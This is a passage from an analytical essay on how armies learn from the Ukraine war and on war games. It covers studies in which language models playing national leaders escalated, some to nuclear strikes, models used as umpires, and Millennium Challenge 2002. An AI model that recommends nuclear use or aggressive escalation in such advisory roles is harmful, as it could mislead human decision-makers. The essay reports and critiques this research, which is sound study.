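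Ukrainian troops have also played the enemy in Western exercises. In April and May 2026, an American armoured brigade exercised in Germany against a smaller team from Ukraine's 412th Brigade, a drone unit known as Nemesis. *We Need to Do Better* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the American brigade attacked several times and that the Ukrainians destroyed it as a fighting force. Press accounts credit a small Ukrainian team with a similar success against NATO units at Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia. The Hedgehog story has been widely repeated, but the result in Germany is more reliable.

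Exercise results depend on the umpires' rules, as they did before 1914. In Ukraine, drone crews are priority targets for artillery, mortars and other drones. If the American brigade could not shell and jam the crews as freely as it would in war, the exercise overstated their success. If the umpires let damaged tanks fight on, the exercise understated the crews' success. Even so, the brigade learned what it is like to attack under constant observation, which it could not have learned from a report. The US Army also chose to face the Ukrainians, whereas Edward Spears's brigadier sent him back to barracks for a similar demonstration.

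### A lasting change, or this war only

Officers who doubt that future wars will resemble Ukraine's have serious arguments. Neither air force controls the sky over the front, whereas NATO expects to control it in its wars. The front hardly moves, which suits drone crews. Ukraine also turned to drones partly because it was short of artillery shells. The Modern War Institute describes military opinion as swinging between the views that drones change everything and that they are already obsolete. Drones have not ended the stalemate and may have helped cause it. According to the US Army War College's *Innovation and Adaptation Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War 2024*, Russia retook about 4,100 square kilometres in 2024, with estimated casualties of over 430,000, which works out to more than 100 per square kilometre.

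A shortage of shells cannot fully explain the turn to drones, because Russia had far more shells than Ukraine and turned to drones as well. The argument about air power is stronger, but it depends on what NATO could do against Russian air defences, and the American success over Iran is a poor guide to that.

Europeans had good reasons to discount the American Civil War, such as its volunteer armies and thinly settled country, but they mistakenly applied those reasons to everything the war had shown. Soldiers dig trenches because rifles are dangerous, whether or not they are volunteers. Armies could avoid repeating this mistake by asking what conditions each lesson from Ukraine depends on.

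| What observers report | What it may depend on | How another army could check |
|---|---|---|
| Drones cause about 70 per cent of casualties | A front that hardly moves; too few shells | Compare the share in months when the front did move |
| Infantry work in twos and threes | Constant watch from the air | Exercise against an experienced drone unit |
| Reconnaissance pilots fly by hand | Jammed satellite navigation | Fly its own drones under the same jamming |
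| Wounded soldiers may wait over a day for evacuation | Ambulances and helicopters that cannot get near the front | Run a medical exercise in which no vehicle arrives |

An American officer planning for the Pacific could conclude that only some of the lessons in this table apply there. A small drone that flies 20 kilometres is little use between islands hundreds of kilometres apart, but any serious enemy will jam satellite signals.

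Armies may also make the opposite mistake and find support in Ukraine for what they already planned to do. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that the US military may unwittingly pick lessons that suggest it is on the right track, because its modernisation began before the full-scale invasion. Foch read the war in Manchuria this way, as did the French compilers in their sixteenth study.

### What a useful report contains

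Western armies have seen and reported the evidence from Ukraine well, apart from what only the Russian side could show them. They have mostly lost it at deciding and equipping, as with the interceptors, while training has begun to change. A better report cannot buy an interceptor, but it can make it harder for a staff to ignore the evidence without explaining why. A report on terminal guidance, for example, would need these parts:

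1. The question: how often do drones with guidance hit after jamming cuts the link, and how often do drones without it? In 1904 the French staff asked only "Machine guns?"
2. The conditions: the type of drone, the target, the weather and the jamming, and how many launches the observer saw in person. Hardly any foreign officers saw the battle of Nanshan that many of them wrote about.
3. The counter-evidence: launches that missed, and pilots who preferred to switch the guidance off.
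4. A prediction that someone can check: on the army's own range, against its own jammers, guided drones will hit at least three times as often as unguided ones. If the true rates are 75 and 15 per cent, twenty launches of each kind would probably settle it, with about 15 hits against 3.
5. A named recipient, who must reply by a set date with either a change or a reason for refusing one. Nobody knows whether anyone in Vienna acted on Boleslawsky's report from America.
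6. A route for dissent: a junior observer who disagrees can add a page that goes to the same recipient, and no superior can remove it. The War Office never printed Montagu Gerard's reports from Manchuria.

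## War games played with and about AI

The American brigade that lost to Ukrainian drone crews in Germany learned from an exercise that required a training area and real tanks. A war game on a map or a computer costs much less, and language models have cut the cost further. *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (Turn Zero, 2026), by James Moorhouse, who runs war games in Australia, reports that these models can already draft a scenario, play the enemy fairly well, help with adjudication and write a first version of the report. A designer can now run a scenario thousands of times before any human plays it.

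Besides games like these, which use AI to study war, an army can run games to study AI, by giving human officers an AI tool and an enemy who knows its faults. Researchers have published many experiments in which models play each other, but far fewer in which a human staff has to cope with a model's mistakes. A general about to rely on Maven would learn more from the second kind.

### Models as heads of state

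Most later studies respond to one that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. Copies of a single model played eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis. Each day every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model summarised the results for the next day. Rivera's team scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. They tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons, and the team found no pattern that predicted when they would escalate. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, which companies use to make models behave as people prefer.

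The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts who had worked in teams to play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly resembled the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario shifted their choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists made little difference to the players' choices, which suggests that a model may be a poor stand-in for a particular leader.

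Elbaum and Panter thought users could fix much of this escalation themselves. They reran part of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral 7B, and changed its instructions and its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. An instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. The countries still became more hostile over the fortnight, but more slowly. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. That is a lot to conclude from one small model. The game also did not measure whether any country achieved its aims, as they acknowledge, so a country that gave way on everything would have scored best.

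*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and stronger players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and told only that player.

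In almost all the games, at least one player used battlefield nuclear weapons, according to King's College London, where Payne works. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of the accident rule. Eight of the thirty options were concessions, and no player chose any of them. GPT-5.2 held back and lost every game without a deadline, but in games with one it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won three-quarters of them.

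These results seem to conflict with the largest study of the year. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying which real country made the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of the escalation answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

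Part of the gap arises because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were in a continuing crisis that one side would win, while Jensen's answered one multiple-choice question at a time.

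The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

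The language of a question can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where launching always had the highest payoff. Each model read the same history of nine rounds and then made one decision. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### Does the model escalate, or the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, expected the same results as Payne. They gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and the players found ways out of it. The players did so again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear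 weapons.

Other analysts blame the models' training text, which contains far more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the cause is the goals that designers write into the game. They played each version only a few times, and their players made free-form moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they cannot say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out. If they are right, the earlier results partly reflect the scenarios, and readers may have mistaken assumptions for results, as readers of Grierson's 1905 game did.

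It is also unclear how closely models play like people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of American graduate students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. Two groups of students might not have matched each other much better, though.

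Margo Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would miss how weird people are.

### Models as umpires

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, worries about games in which a model both plays and umpires, because its language then shapes both the actions and their results in the game. He wants no such game to inform planning or doctrine without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The temptation to use models is strong because adjudication is slow. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few seminars at the college tried using models to speed it up in the last academic year.

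*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much the umpire affects whether actions succeed. It took 378 actions from nine scripted games about a cyber incident, kept every die roll fixed, and had different umpires rule on them again. In one example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and rolls 10 on a twenty-sided die. Under the rulebook, the claim sets a target of 9 and the player's good arguments add 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using its own judgement, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails.

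When a model ruled freely on the same actions twice, it changed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes. When it started from the rulebook's number and could only adjust it, it changed 3 to 6 per cent. This result fits Klemens Meckel's case for keeping Prussia's tables for the effects of fire. A panel of four models disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but most of the changes cancelled out and the total number of successes rose by only 8, so an organiser who checked only the success rate would not have noticed the disagreements.

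The rulebook's rulings were consistent but not necessarily right. They gave the players' actions an average 74 per cent chance of success, while the players themselves had claimed 58.5 per cent.

### Ten thousand games with the same mistake

Suppose a real attack with drones would succeed 40 per cent of the time. The AI umpire wrongly assumes that the drones' radio links always survive jamming, so in the game the attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Staff officers play the game repeatedly and count the successes.

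| Games played | Success rate they will see, 19 times in 20 | Does this range include the true 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30–90% | Yes |
| 100 | 50–70% | No |
| 1,000 | 57–63% | No |
| 10,000 | 59–61% | No |

A careful officer would still think 40 per cent possible after ten games, but would be almost certain of the wrong answer after ten thousand. Repetition averages out the luck of the dice, but the assumption about jamming is the same in every game. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the hundredth weighing as wrong as the first. Lowering a model's temperature has a similar effect. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, it narrowed the range of escalation scores from about 1–12 to 1–5, which made the model more predictable but did not show that it behaved any more like a real government.

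Adding other companies' models helps only if they make different mistakes. The models are trained on much of the same text, and Solopova and colleagues found that they agreed slightly more with one another than with the students. Models can also repeat historical events instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the war. Playing more games doesn't correct an error that all of them share, and the German staff would have had the same problem if it had played ten thousand games without machine guns.

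Running a war game thousands of times is useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The staff could play 5,000 games in which the links survive jamming and 5,000 in which they fail. If the attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time in the first set and 30 per cent in the second, the result depends heavily on jamming, and the staff knows to measure how often the links survive it. A trial on a jamming range might show that they survive one time in three. The estimated chance of success is then a third of 60 plus two-thirds of 30, or 40 per cent.

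### People against the machine

The US Marine Corps plans to run an online tournament called Mindgame from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that players will fight an AI opponent in a simulation that includes drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The opponent, from the firm Strategy Robot, uses game theory to plan and adapt rather than following a script. Afterwards, a language model will discuss each player's strengths and weaknesses with them.

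The tournament should give officers good practice against an enemy that surprises them. But a program that searches for winning moves will exploit a flaw in the simulation as readily as a mistake by its opponent, so the organisers will need to check whether its best moves would work at sea. The tournament also doesn't test how a staff fights when it depends on an AI of its own.

The Army War College came closer to that with the game that exposed Donovan's faults. Wilcox and Pfaff reported plans for another game in spring 2026, for the new Western Hemisphere Command. That game would also be used to set standards for judging such tools. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, a group that works on nuclear risk, wants games used to find ways AI advice could mislead human players in a nuclear crisis.

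### A game that could prove its sponsor wrong

Suppose a brigade is about to adopt software that marks likely targets on a map and proposes strikes. Its officers believe it will let them hit twice as many targets with no more mistakes. A game that could show them to be wrong might go like this:

1. The officers write down their predictions: how many targets each team will hit, how many wrong ones, and what result would make them change the plan. Epstein wrote his predictions before his experiment, and so could report honestly that the cancelling changes had surprised him.
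2. Several teams play the same scenario in the four versions below. No team plays twice, because it would know where the enemy was, and nobody tells the teams whether to trust the software.
3. The opposing side gets the same software a month early and may use any weakness it finds. The umpires can rule that a trick would fail, if they give reasons in writing, but they cannot forbid one because it spoils the schedule.
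4. The organisers publish the rules before play, including the software's error rates and the odds of jamming. Afterwards a second umpire rules on the same moves and dice, and the organisers report how many results change. They also say how many rulings each conclusion depends on, since one finding from the exercise Epstein studied rested on just 15.
5. A named officer must answer the findings by a set date, as with a useful report from Ukraine. Moorhouse says that a long wait often follows a war-game report before anyone does anything with it.

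| Version | What the staff works with | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Maps, reports and the usual databases | Crediting the software with results a good staff gets anyway |
| Reliable | Software that works as advertised | Finding targets faster than the brigade can strike them |
| Degraded | Old records of some sites, with no warning | Treating silence from the software as a check, as staff allegedly did at Minab |
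| Deceived | Decoys that the software labels as launchers | Automation bias, and wasted missiles |

Each version has three teams, and the scenario has four sites that are no longer military, so each version offers twelve chances to strike a wrong target. If the teams without AI strike two of the twelve and the teams with degraded AI strike nine, the brigade has a problem, but a result of two against four could easily be luck. Turn Zero suggests using cheap AI runs to find the situations that matter most and saving the human players for those, which seems a sensible use of a small budget.

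### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous American example of an unwelcome result is Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that US Joint Forces Command held in the summer of 2002. It combined computer simulation with real troops, about 13,500 people in all, to test a faster, more networked way of fighting. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002) quotes a briefing before the exercise in which the command's head, General William Kernan, called it "the key to military transformation."

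Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. He expected Blue to listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle. When Blue gave him an ultimatum, he struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking sixteen ships in the simulation. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says Red launched some of its attacks from commercial ships and beat the naval force in ten minutes.

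The organisers put the ships back and carried on. Van Riper, who stepped down as Red's commander partway through, later complained that they had also told Red to expose its air defences and not to fire on aircraft carrying Blue's troops. The command conceded in its final report that Red's free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

The organisers had a reasonable defence. Thousands of real soldiers were waiting to practise landings on fixed dates, and the exercise had many other things to test. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was better to revive the destroyed force and get thirteen more days of experiment from it. Some defenders add that the simulation placed the ships closer to shore than a real fleet would sail, which made Red's attack too easy.

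Restoring the ships was justified, just as a chess teacher might reset the board after a quick checkmate. Some limits on Red were also reasonable, because real paratroopers had to land. But the command was not justified in announcing that the exercise had validated its main concepts, because a force that wins after the organisers have restricted its enemy has shown only that it can win under those restrictions.

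Written predictions would have made it harder to treat the lost ships as an interruption, because somebody would have had to compare the losses with what Blue expected. If the ships really were too close to shore, the organisers could have moved them and let Red attack again. Published rules would have shown which limits the troops' schedule required and which merely helped Blue. But nobody could have played an exercise of this size several times. The command needed to run a small, cheap game first, in which Red could use its most damaging tactics, then hold a live exercise for training, and make a different claim for each.

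### The limits of any game

A game can show that a brigade will be in trouble if enemy decoys fool its software a third of the time, but only trials and combat can show how often they will. Players also know that nobody will die, and they tend to act boldly because a game in which nothing happens is dull. A Red team may be cleverer or more foolish than the real enemy. There is hardly any evidence against which to check games about nuclear crises, since no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. The brigade would also have to repeat at least part of its game whenever the software's maker replaced the model.

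These limits make a game better at disproving a plan than at confirming it. A single Red team that finds a trick the software cannot handle teaches the brigade something useful, even if nobody knows how likely a real enemy is to find it.

In Millennium Challenge the players saw the weakness and reported it, but the command discounted the evidence when it interpreted the result. Interpretation is also the problem with the language-model games. Researchers have reported them in detail but do not yet agree whether the models or the scenarios caused the escalation.
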